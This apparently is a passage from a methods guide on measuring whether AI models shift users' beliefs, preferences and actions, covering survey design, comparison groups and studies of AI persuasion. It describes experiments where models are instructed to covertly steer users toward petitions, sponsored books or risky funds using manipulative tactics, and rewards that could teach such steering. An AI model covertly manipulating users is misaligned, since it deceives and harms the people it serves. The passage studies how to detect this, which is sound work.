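An honest report earns the most on average, but not by much. The expected loss from misreporting is the square of the distance from the true belief, so a report that is 20 points off costs four cents and one that is 5 points off costs a quarter of a cent. Honesty is also the best strategy only for people who care solely about the average payment. Someone who dislikes risk may report 50% to be sure of 75 cents. In theory, paying people in chances to win a fixed prize instead of money removes that problem.

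Researchers can pay participants for accurate answers only if someone can establish whether the statement is true. They can check a claim about a television against its specification sheet, and a forecast against what later happens, but they can't check the claim that a tax on sugary drinks would be fair. If they paid according to expert opinion instead, participants would earn most by reporting what they expected the experts to think, even if they disagreed. This method therefore mostly can't be used for political views, which are the standard example of a delicate state.

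Paying may also change the conversation. People who know they will earn money for being right may question an assistant harder than they would at home. Researchers can avoid this by paying only for the final answer and announcing the payment after the conversation ends.

### What a first answer adds

If participants are randomly assigned to groups, researchers can skip the question before the conversation and compare only the groups' final answers. Small effects are then harder to detect because participants' opinions already differed before the conversation. Asking beforehand lets researchers account for much of that variation, either by comparing average shifts or by adjusting final answers statistically for first answers.

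The gain depends on the correlation between the two answers, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they vary exactly in step. Write *r* for this correlation and *s* for the standard deviation of answers on each occasion. Final answers have standard deviation *s*, shifts have *s*√(2(1 − *r*)), and adjusted final answers have *s*√(1 − *r*²). With *s* at 25 points:

| Correlation | Final answers only | Shifts | Adjusted final answers |
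|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 | 27.4 | 22.9 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 22.4 | 20.0 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 11.2 | 10.9 |

The number of participants a study needs grows with the square of these figures. At a correlation of 0.8, a study that adjusts for first answers needs about a third as many people as one that doesn't use them. At 0.4, comparing raw shifts is worse than ignoring the first answer, because subtracting it adds more noise than it removes. Adjusting is never worse than either alternative in this table, so it is the safer analysis.

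Many researchers used to avoid asking people about their beliefs at the start of an experiment, because the question itself might change the result. People may stick to their first answer to look consistent, or the question may start them thinking about the subject before the conversation begins. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested this in six studies in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*. They found that designs with repeated questions tended to give the same results as designs without them, but much more precisely, and they encouraged researchers to use repeated questions.

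A much larger replication found that asking for people's opinions beforehand can shrink the measured effect. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, gave six short experiments to 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. They asked each person for an opinion before and after four of the experiments, chosen at random, and only after the other two. In one experiment, they told people that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. On the survey platform Prolific, this raised support for aid by 11.1 points out of 100 among people asked only afterwards, and by 6.8 points among those also asked beforehand.

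Across all 18 comparisons (six experiments in three panels), asking twice reduced the measured effect by an average of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 29%. Sixteen of the comparisons showed a smaller effect, but the reduction was clear in only five, and one comparison showed a clear increase. The reduction was therefore easy to miss in any one experiment, which may explain why the six earlier studies did not find it.

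Three of the six experiments used the before-and-after design that suits a test of an assistant, and the other three showed everyone two versions of a question. In the before-and-after experiments, asking first shrank the estimated effect by 21% on average and cut the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, by a median of 41%. Asking first therefore usually makes the estimate more accurate. Suppose the true effect of an assistant is 3 points, and a study that asks only afterwards has a standard error of 1.5. Asking first would bias the estimate downwards by about 0.6 but reduce the standard error to about 0.9, for a typical total error of 1.1 instead of 1.5. Asking only afterwards becomes more accurate when the true effect is more than about four times the standard error of a study that asks only afterwards, which requires a large effect or a very large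 study.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies, though in the abstract of their revised version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, they recommend it in "many" applications.

This bias is a bigger problem for a test of a path-specific objective than for most studies, because the developer hopes to find no shift. If the bias shrinks a true shift of 2.4 points by a fifth, the measured shift is 1.9, which is below a margin of 2. A developer who wants to call a shift negligible should allow for this when setting the margin. The bias matters less when comparing two kinds of training. If the shifts in the rewarded direction were 6 points after ordinary training and 0.5 after path-specific training, shrinking both by a fifth would give 4.8 and 0.4, and the first would still be 12 times the second.

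The reason the effect shrinks is less certain. Half of the people whose answers changed said their view had stayed about the same, so many of them can't have been deliberately matching an answer they remembered. The shrinkage was concentrated among people who correctly reported whether they had changed, which fits with people wanting to be consistent. But the researchers asked that question after the treatment, and the treatment affected who answered correctly, so the comparison between these groups isn't randomized.

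Placing the two questions far apart in the survey did not help. If anything, the measured effect fell slightly with each extra item between them. But both questions were always in the same survey, so the result doesn't show what would happen if participants gave their first answer a week earlier. The treatments were also only a sentence or two long. A conversation gives people many more chances to state a view and then feel bound by it, so the measured effect could well shrink by a different amount.

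### Leaving out the first question for some people

A study can check for this problem itself by choosing at random who answers beforehand. With one assistant and one placebo conversation, this makes four groups, an arrangement known as the *Solomon four-group design*. With invented results:

| | Average final answer, assistant | Average final answer, placebo | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
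| Asked before and after | 58 | 54 | 4 |
| Asked only after | 59 | 54 | 5 |

The first question seems to have reduced the treatment effect by one point. It had no effect on the placebo group, so asking alone did not change beliefs on average. The design's weakness is that the one-point reduction is a difference between two estimates and carries the noise of both. Jordan and colleagues needed thousands of people to establish a reduction of this relative size. In a study of ordinary size, leaving out the question for some participants would reveal only a very large effect of asking, and it would lose precision for those participants.

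The same choice of timing arises for questions used to find out who is most affected. A developer who suspects that people who trust AI shift further could ask participants about their trust beforehand, but that might make them wary. Asking afterwards is no better, because the conversation may have changed their trust. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse studies that ask these questions before the treatment, after it, or at one of those times chosen at random. For each design, they calculate the range of answers consistent with the data and show how further assumptions narrow it.

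Some researchers go further and give every participant both treatments, with a question after each. Here, each participant would talk with the assistant and have the placebo conversation, in random order. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that combining the two rounds is valid only if the effects that carry over from the first round into the second are equal, on average, for both orders.

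Conversations that change minds are likely to break this condition. Suppose an assistant raises a belief by 4 points, and 3 of those points last through the placebo conversation that follows. In the first round, people who talked with the assistant are 4 points ahead. In the second, people who just talked with it are up 4 points, but those who talked with it earlier are still up 3, so the difference is only 1. The average over both rounds is 2.5 points, while the true effect is 4.

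A statistical test for carryover offers little protection. Liu and Zhang took data from a real experiment with an effect of about 0.28 on a three-point scale and added an artificial carryover of 0.20 to one of the two orders, and the usual test did not detect it. They still favour the design when researchers have a substantive reason to expect equal carryover and report how much inequality would overturn the result. The first round is also a valid experiment by itself, and it is better to plan on that round alone when an assistant may change a belief for longer than a few minutes.

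### When only believers take part

Costello and colleagues analysed only people who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or higher, since someone who doesn't believe a theory can't be talked out of it. A cut-off like this makes beliefs appear to fall even if nobody changes their mind. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, comes from noise in the first answer.

Imagine 300 people whose beliefs never change. On any occasion, each gives an answer either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal chance. The study admits those who score above 50:

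| Steady belief | People | Possible first answers | Admitted | Average first answer of those admitted | Their average second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100 | 35 or 55 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| 55 | 100 | 45 or 65 | 50 | 65 | 55 |
| 75 | 100 | 65 or 85 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| All | 300 | | 200 | 67.5 | 62.5 |

The admitted group's average falls by 5 points even though nobody's beliefs have changed. Near the cut-off, the study admits people whose first answer overstated their belief and turns away people with the same belief whose first answer understated it. When the admitted people answer again, their errors are as likely to be low as high, so their average drops.

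A placebo group that passed the same cut-off also drops by 5 points. If the treatment group fell by 12, the treatment effect is −7. Costello and colleagues included such a placebo group in their second experiment, in which 203 people talked with an AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Researchers can also ask the question twice before the conversation, using one answer to decide whom to admit and the other as the baseline. In the example, the new baseline would average 62.5, and the false drop would disappear.

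The same thing can happen when nobody is excluded. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had a language model argue for a statement if the participant's first rating was 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. They counted movement in the direction of the argument as persuasion. People who first rated the statement too low by chance tend to rate it higher the second time, and people who rated it too high tend to rate it lower, so both count as persuaded even if the conversation had no effect. The raw shift includes this false persuasion, but the study removes it by comparing participants with people who rated one statement and discussed an unrelated one.

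### Asking after every turn

Asking people only before and after a conversation can miss large changes in between. Suppose Alice rates the harm of fast food at 70 before a conversation, then at 58, 60, 63 and 64 after the assistant's successive replies. Her overall shift is −6, but the first reply lowered her rating by 12 points and she then recovered half of that. A developer who saw all five ratings would know which reply to read. Moore and colleagues collected series like this by repeating the question after every message from the model. They found that about half of their participants barely changed their ratings, while the others shifted early and then partly returned to their original ratings.

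Asking the question after every turn also interrupts the conversation and reminds participants that the study is about one particular belief. Each answer gives them another position to be consistent with. In the four-turn conversations that Moore and colleagues ran, participants rated the same statement six times, including before and after. The shrinkage Jordan and colleagues measured came from a single earlier question. Repeated questions might instead increase belief change, by making people notice an argument they would otherwise have skimmed.

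To measure how much questions asked during the conversation affect people's answers, a developer can ask a random half of participants only at the start and the end, then compare the two halves' final answers. Another option is to interrupt each participant once, at a randomly chosen turn. Averages over many people then show how belief changes through the conversation, but not how any one person's belief changes from turn to turn. The main result of a test is safer if it comes from people who weren't interrupted, since ordinary users talk to the assistant without interruption.

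### Which other beliefs to ask about

An assistant can change a related belief without changing the one being measured. Suppose Alice's assistant remarks that the food industry pays for a lot of nutrition research. She still rates the harm of fast food at 70, but her trust in published studies falls from 65 to 50. The next article on the dangers of burgers will probably persuade her less than it would have before. A test with a single statement about fast food would record no influence.

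No study can ask about everything, so the developer should start with the training reward, which suggests which user beliefs would lead to higher reward. If users' ratings determine the reward, almost any assistant benefits when the user thinks it is reliable, whatever the conversation was about. Nearly every test should therefore measure trust in the assistant. *The Hidden Puppet Master* chose its statements on a similar principle. Participants who told the chatbot they felt lonely rated whether AI can provide emotional or mental health support, because the hidden incentive in that scenario was to make users depend on it.

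The definition of the delicate state suggests further questions to ask users. If a path-specific objective protects only a user's view of two meal plans, the assistant can still earn reward by changing the user's trust in dietitians. The test should measure that trust too, because any remaining incentive would act on it.

It also helps to ask about the beliefs that support the main one. Moore and colleagues had 76 people rate both the statement under discussion and a set of related beliefs before and after the conversation. Someone who thinks social media are making people stupid may think so because they believe short videos shorten attention spans. If the assistant weakens that supporting belief, the main one may weaken later, even if it has not changed by the end of the conversation.

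As a check, researchers can ask people to rate one or two statements unrelated to the conversation. If ratings of a claim about public libraries, for example, also rise, people may simply have become more agreeable or started placing the slider further to the right.

Every added question raises the chance of a false alarm. If an assistant has no influence and a study tests five independent beliefs at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to shift is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 20 beliefs it is 64%. The developer should name a few side beliefs in advance, correct for the number of tests, and treat shifts in any other beliefs as leads for a new study.

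Side questions should come after the main one, so that they can't affect its answer. Most of them don't need to be asked before the conversation. Participants can't say how much they trust an assistant they haven't used yet, but random assignment makes it fair to compare the groups' trust afterwards. Leaving these questions out of the first round makes the comparison less precise, but it keeps participants from starting the conversation with a list of things to watch for.

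## Measuring preferences and actions

Researchers can check many beliefs against the facts, but they can't check preferences this way, because no fact makes it correct to prefer meal plan A to meal plan B. They can only have people rate options, choose between them, pay for them or act on them, and these methods often give different results.

### Preferences that form while people answer

One reason for the disagreement is that people often work out what they prefer only when someone asks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the human ratings that developers use to train assistants, reviews sixty years of evidence for this. People build a preference from whatever considerations come to mind, so the form of the question affects the answer. Some choose A over B and then rate B higher. Similarly, *A theory of appropriateness with applications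 to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) says that a fully rational person would put foods in the same order whether picking between pairs or ranking the whole list, but that real people very probably would not.

These inconsistencies can change aggregate results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

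Comparing with a placebo group removes any effect the question has on both groups, but it doesn't show what the assistant changed. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates a person's underlying priorities from the process that turns them into an answer. Suppose an assistant keeps mentioning that plan A is quick to cook. A participant who then rates plan A higher may care more about speed than before, or may just be thinking about speed while moving the slider.

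Asking in two formats helps tell these apart. If the rating and a later choice both move towards A, the change is more likely to be in what people want. Ghafouri and colleagues list other signs of a genuine preference: it lasts, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what people choose, and fits their related attitudes.

### Rating options and dividing a budget

The simplest measure is a rating between two options, like the 0-to-100 scale for the two meal plans. It picks up small changes, and researchers can use it before and after the conversation. However, participants lose nothing by answering carelessly or politely, and a move from 55 to 60 may never affect what they eat.

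Dividing a budget makes people give something up. Participants might split £10 of grocery vouchers between the two plans, knowing that they will receive the vouchers. Google DeepMind's researchers have also used allocation tasks. In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI fundraiser gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked with a professional human fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new donation decision and detected neither effect.

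Some people allocate the whole budget to one option, which turns a graded measure into a yes-or-no answer. Researchers therefore often report both how many people gave and how much the givers gave. In this experiment, the AI beat the human fundraisers by 6.0 percentage points on the first measure and 12.9 on the second. The comparison among givers is less trustworthy because the conversation affected who gave. The average over all participants, including those who gave nothing, keeps the benefit of random assignment.

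Hypothetical budgets are cheaper than real ones, but people are more generous with imaginary money. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's personality affects donations, acknowledges this and cites earlier research suggesting that the pattern across groups is probably the same with real money.

### Finding out what people would pay

A price measures the strength of a preference in units anyone can understand. People may misstate the most they would pay, for instance to sound generous or to get a bargain, but the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure removes the reason to do so.

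The experimenter gives each participant £10 and asks for the most they would pay for a box of plan A's ingredients. A computer then draws a price at random between £0 and £10. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the participant buys the box at that price. Otherwise they keep the £10 and get no box.

Someone who values the box at £6 does best by saying £6. Saying £8 instead changes the outcome only if the price lands between £6 and £8, in which case they pay more than the box is worth to them. Saying £4 changes the outcome only if the price lands between £4 and £6, in which case they miss a box they would have been glad to buy. An honest answer gains them £1.80 on average, compared with £1.60 for either of the others. To compare the plans, researchers can ask for a price for each box and then pick at random which one is for sale.

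The procedure works only if people understand it. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott tested it with a card that participants could exchange for $2, so the correct selling price was $2. Most participants named a price more than five cents away from that. Cason and Plott traced the errors to participants misunderstanding the rules, although the errors resembled the unstable preferences that psychologists describe. A developer could run a practice round with such a card before the conversation to see which participants understand the procedure.

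Asking people what they would pay avoids the confusion but produces inflated figures. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that hypothetical amounts exceeded real ones by 21% on average, and by more for expensive products. If both groups in an experiment overstate by 21%, the difference between them also grows by 21%, so true averages of £6 and £5 would appear as £7.26 and £6.05. This exaggerates a real effect but doesn't create a false one, unless the conversation also changes how much people overstate.

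The real procedure needs a finished product to sell. It suits meal boxes, but nobody can buy a fairer tax system for £6.

### Choosing between described options

Researchers can also infer what people want from many choices between options that each combine several features, a method called *choice-based conjoint analysis*. For example, one weekly meal plan might cost £40, take 20 minutes a day to cook and include meat twice, while another costs £30, takes 45 minutes a day and includes no meat. Participants can usually choose neither, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature affects their choices.

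This shows which preference changed. If an assistant makes people care more about cooking time, they will pay more to save the same 20 minutes, even when choosing between plans the assistant never mentioned. It is also harder for participants to guess which feature interests the researchers.

People have to make many choices under this method, and the results depend on the model. The answers can also be unstable, as they were in Jenke and King's surveys, which mostly used questions of this type. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods like this one overstated real prices by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did, although marketing textbooks recommend the method for estimating prices because it resembles shopping. Researchers can give people a reason to choose carefully by picking one of their choices at random and carrying it out.

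### Watching what people choose

The most direct evidence is what people do when the choice is real. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers of e-books pick a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were sponsored. With the search engine, which placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, close to the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books, 61.2% picked one.

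Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the condition, and no difference between conditions was statistically significant. The chatbot had changed which book many people picked without clearly changing how much they valued their pick, so measuring only the value would not have revealed the steering. The $1 offer is also a coarse measure, because it detects a change in how much someone values the book only when that value crosses $1.

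Real acts have drawbacks as measurements. A yes-or-no act gives less information about each person than a rating does, so a study needs more participants. Researchers usually can't measure the act before the conversation, because someone who has already signed a petition has already made the decision. The act also doesn't show why the person did it.

### Wanting more risk, or seeing less of it

Suppose a user prefers a cautious savings fund, A, and picks a riskier one, B, after talking with an assistant. The user may want more risk than before, or may now think B is safer. The difference matters to a developer whose objective protects users' appetite for risk but allows the assistant to inform them about funds.

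A simple model shows how either change could produce the same pick. Let the user value a fund at

value = expected return − *c* × chance of losing money

with both quantities in percentage points, and *c* standing for how much the user minds risk. Fund A returns 4% on average and has a 10% chance of losing money in a year. Fund B returns 7%, and at first the user correctly puts its chance of a loss at 40%.

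| | Believed chance that B loses money | *c* | Value of A | Value of B | Pick | Pick when a description states the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 40% | 0.20 | 2 | −1 | A | cautious fund |
| After, if the belief changed | 20% | 0.20 | 2 | 3 | B | cautious fund |
| After, if the preference changed | 40% | 0.05 | 3.5 | 5 | B | risky fund |

Two extra questions distinguish the cases in the last two rows. The first, which measures the belief, is "How likely is fund B to lose money over the next year?" In the second, users are given the facts and choose between two unnamed funds: one returns 4% and loses money in one year out of ten, and the other returns 7% and loses money in four years out of ten. A user who has only come to believe that fund B is safer will still choose the more cautious 4% fund.

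The answers to both questions can be misleading. People who have just picked B may lower their estimate of its risk to justify the pick, so it is worth asking a random half for the estimate first. An apparent taste for risk can also come from some other belief. If the assistant has convinced someone that inflation will erode cautious savings, they would choose the risky fund in the description too, even though they mind losses as much as before. Stating the returns after inflation would avoid this problem. If neither answer has changed and the user still picks B, they may just be following the assistant's advice.

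Another check is to give everyone the true figures for both funds afterwards and let them pick again. If the difference between the assistant group and the placebo group disappears, a changed belief probably caused the difference. The correction should contain only the figures, because disclosing the motive can also influence people's choices. Salvi and colleagues told participants which books had been sponsored and what the experiment was for, then repeated the $1 offer. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points after the persuasive chats, which the researchers attribute to people reacting against manipulation.

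### From attitudes to political acts

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI's effects on attitudes and actions. Its two experiments included 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their support for a real petition and for the organization behind it on seven-point scales. The petitions covered subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. The treatment group then talked for about seven minutes with a language model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim, while a control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. Afterwards, everyone rated their support again and could sign the petition. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address, agreed to receive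 updates and submitted the form.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, the conversation raised the petition signing rate by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also gave the organization 8 pence more of their bonus. They clicked 2.3 more times in a dull task that earned the organization up to £3, though that effect depended on the child poverty petition. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they had raised with the organization when they could switch it to another charity. In the second experiment, with 9,950 responses and new persuasion strategies, the signing rate rose by 19.7 percentage points. Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organization by 0.18.

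Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment (five models combined with three types of conversation) and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero, but with so few conditions the 95% confidence intervals are wide. By a standard approximation, they run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong link remains possible.

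In the second experiment, the effect of individual strategies on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and for some strategies it was not statistically significant. Every strategy still raised signing, by 16.2 to 23.7 points. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures. In both experiments, conditions in which people reported learning more tended to have larger effects on attitudes (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but reported learning had no clear relation to signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

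Attitudes also moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. People who already gave the highest rating could not move up, but a robustness check suggested that this does not explain the split. The split makes sense, because supporters need a reason to act today more than they need another argument, but the analysis was exploratory and so is weaker evidence than the main effects.

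These actions required little of participants. A signature takes a minute and an email address, the donated money was a bonus from the study, and the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects would extend to more demanding behaviour such as vaccination or dieting.

Even so, an assistant can pass an attitude test while changing what people do. A developer who tested the weakest of the eight strategies only on attitudes might have called it harmless, although it raised signing by at least 16 points. Those models had instructions to collect signatures, but a training reward that depends on what users do could teach an assistant to do the same. A path-specific objective that protects only political views would not prevent this, because spurring existing supporters to act does not change their views. The developer would also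 have to treat people's readiness to act as delicate.

A test of whether an assistant mobilizes people needs participants who already agree with the side its reward favours, and it needs to give them a way to act. With a reversed reward, researchers could offer everyone two real petitions, one for a tax on sugary drinks and one against it, and score each person +1 for signing the first and −1 for signing the second. They should report the results separately for people who supported the tax, opposed it or had no view beforehand, because an assistant that mobilizes whichever side its reward favours may not change the average opinion.

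## Running a randomized study with human participants

After choosing what to measure, such as a rating, a purchase or a petition signature, researchers run the study in six steps. They recruit participants, ask about their beliefs or preferences, randomly assign them to an assistant or a comparison group, let them have the conversation, repeat the questions, and debrief them. The hardest decisions are which comparison group to use and how much to tell participants beforehand.

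### From recruitment to debriefing

Most recent studies recruit through online panels such as Prolific, CloudResearch and Cint, which pay people to take part. Many people who sign up don't suit the study. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues started with 3,988 people and analysed 1,290. The largest group they excluded, 1,828 people, had not described a conspiracy theory they believed. Exclusions based only on what people did before the conversation are harmless, but exclusions based on anything that happened during it may leave the experimental groups no longer comparable.

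Researchers also have to make sure a person is writing the replies. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* disabled copying and pasting, because a participant who gets another chatbot to answer isn't being tested.

Random assignment should come after the first questions, so that participants' answers can't be affected by knowing their group. Software usually assigns each person on arrival, and the chat window should look the same in every group. Groups of equal size give the most precise comparison between two conditions. *DeliberationBench* instead gave each participant a 75% chance of discussing a policy and a 25% chance of having the placebo conversation, which is a sensible split when several models are compared with the same placebo group.

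The conversations are short. *DeliberationBench* asked participants to send at least two messages and allowed up to ten. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Participants sent four or five messages on average, totalling about 120 words, and the models wrote between 820 and 2,580 words in reply. A minimum length stops people from skipping the conversation, but it makes some of them talk longer than they would outside the study.

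After the conversation, participants answer the main question again, then make any choice or purchase decision the study includes, and then answer the side questions. The debriefing comes last because it tells them what the study was about.

### What each comparison group subtracts

A person's answer can move for several reasons at once. In an invented example, suppose that people who talk with a food assistant move 4.5 points towards meal plan A. Answering the same question twice accounts for 1 point, typing to a chatbot for 0.5, learning facts about the plans for 2, and the assistant's slant for 1. If these parts simply add up, the choice of comparison group decides which of them the study reports:

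| Comparison group | Answering twice | Typing to a chatbot | Facts | Slant | Average shift | Measured effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Placebo conversation | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Balanced text | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| One-sided text | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | −1.5 |
| Same model, ordinary training | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 7.5 | −3 |

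The same assistant appears to move people towards plan A by 3.5 points or away from it by 3.

A control group that has no conversation is the cheapest to run, but the measured effect then includes any effect of simply using a chatbot. This mattered for *DeliberationBench* because six of its twelve topics concerned how people interact with chatbots, and chatting about anything might have changed opinions on those. Its control group had a placebo conversation about travel, which removed that part of the effect. A placebo works less well when the outcome is trust in AI, because a pleasant chat about travel may also build trust, and the comparison would then subtract part of the effect the developer wants to measure. Adding a small group with no conversation would show how large that part is.

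Some researchers leave out the placebo group. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did so because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who discussed an unrelated topic. That was reasonable for effects of about 13 points, but a developer who hopes to show that a shift is smaller than 2 points can't assume from other studies that a placebo group would show no change.

If the control group reads static text, the study measures only how much more the conversation changes beliefs than the text does, and that difference may be close to zero even when the conversation has a large effect. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues replaced the dialogue with a single message tailored to the participant, and it still reduced conspiracy beliefs substantially. If they had used that message as their only control, the dialogue might have seemed to have little effect.

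A validation study needs at least the placebo group and a group that talks to the ordinarily trained model, since only comparison with the ordinarily trained model measures the effect of the training objective. If the developer also wants to know how much of the shift comes from facts that people could have read elsewhere, the study should add a group that reads a balanced text.

### Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation

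One large study shows how much results depend on the comparison group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in total. Each experiment paired one country (the UK, the US or India) with one domain (public policy, finance or health).

In the policy experiments, participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in the UK, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects. Everyone answered on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after.

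The researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions. Under *explicit steering*, the model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics. Under *non-explicit steering*, it had the same kind of goal and an instruction not to deceive or invent misinformation, with no mention of manipulative tactics. Participants in both groups talked with the model for at least five turns. The third group turned over six cards on a screen, each with a short argument for the same side.

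The study counted two kinds of belief change. If people started neutral or on the promoted side, their belief counted as strengthened when they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the promoted end of the scale. For example, if that end was 100, someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. If people started on the other side, their belief counted as flipped when they crossed the midpoint.

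In the policy experiments, participants could then agree to sign a petition and donate some of their bonus to an advocacy group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to meet an adviser and bet a second bonus on the investments they had chosen. In the health experiments, they could ask to consult an adviser and give up bonus money for a trial of the supplement.

The counts in the paper give these percentages:

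| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Flip cards | Odds ratios against the cards (explicit, non-explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% | 1.46, 1.39 |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% | 2.10, 1.83 |
| Policy: petition | 40% | 39% | 34% | 1.34, 1.25 |
| Policy: donation | 15% | 15% | 12% | 1.25, 1.25 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% | 4.76, 3.53 |
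| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% | 3.44, 3.05 |
| Finance: adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% | 1.20, 1.16 |
| Finance: bonus bet | 62% | 60% | 52% | 1.52, 1.38 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% | 1.04, 0.73 |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% | 1.42, 0.79 |
| Health: adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% | 1.07, 1.05 |
| Health: paid trial | 11% | 10% | 10% | 1.16, 1.02 |

An *odds ratio* compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. In the explicit finance group, 316 people strengthened their belief and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. In the card group, the numbers were 99 and 489, so the odds were 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76. The outcome was about three times as common in the finance group (49% versus 17%), not nearly five times.

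In finance, both versions of the model had clearly larger effects than the cards on both belief measures and on the bonus. In policy, their effects on beliefs and the petition were also larger, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. The health results were mixed. Explicit steering flipped more beliefs than the cards did, while non-explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Neither had a clear effect on what people did.

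The actions are harder to interpret than the beliefs. The petition always matched the participant's final view, and the study counted signatures on the side the model or cards had promoted. That count can rise because more people end up on that side, even if nobody becomes more willing to sign. In finance, participants bet on whatever mix of funds they had settled on, even if the model had argued against it. The higher rate of betting therefore shows that people were more willing to back their choice after talking with the model, but not which way the model had moved them.

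### More manipulative tactics, similar results

The researchers also checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, and maligning a group of people. (Whether such cues are what makes influence manipulative is a separate question.) At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

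The model used these tactics more than three times as often when instructed to, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. Across all three domains, they differed significantly on three of the twelve outcomes (strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health). Explicit steering had the larger effect on all three. The study did not count cues in finance or health, so the evidence that more frequent cues need not produce larger effects comes only from the policy experiments.

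That evidence is good but does not rule out a modest effect. The rate of flipped policy beliefs was about 3 percentage points higher under explicit steering than in the other version, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 points lower to 9 points higher. The cue counts are also uncertain, because a language model counted them. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases.

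Individual cues correlated differently with belief change. Participants' beliefs tended to change less in the model's favour in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations that maligned a group or cast doubt on outside sources. These correlations may not reflect the cues' effects. For example, the model may have appealed to fear more often when people were already resisting it, which would make fear look ineffective even if it worked.

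An assistant trained on a path-specific objective could therefore stop using guilt and false urgency and still change its users' beliefs and preferences about as much as before.

### Why the flip cards change the ranking of domains

King (2026) noted in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a statement accompanying the study, that the AI was least effective at manipulating people on health. This is true of the odds ratios, but by raw percentages, explicit steering strengthened beliefs most often in health (59%) and least often in finance (49%). The order reverses because the cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% of people in health but only 17% in finance.

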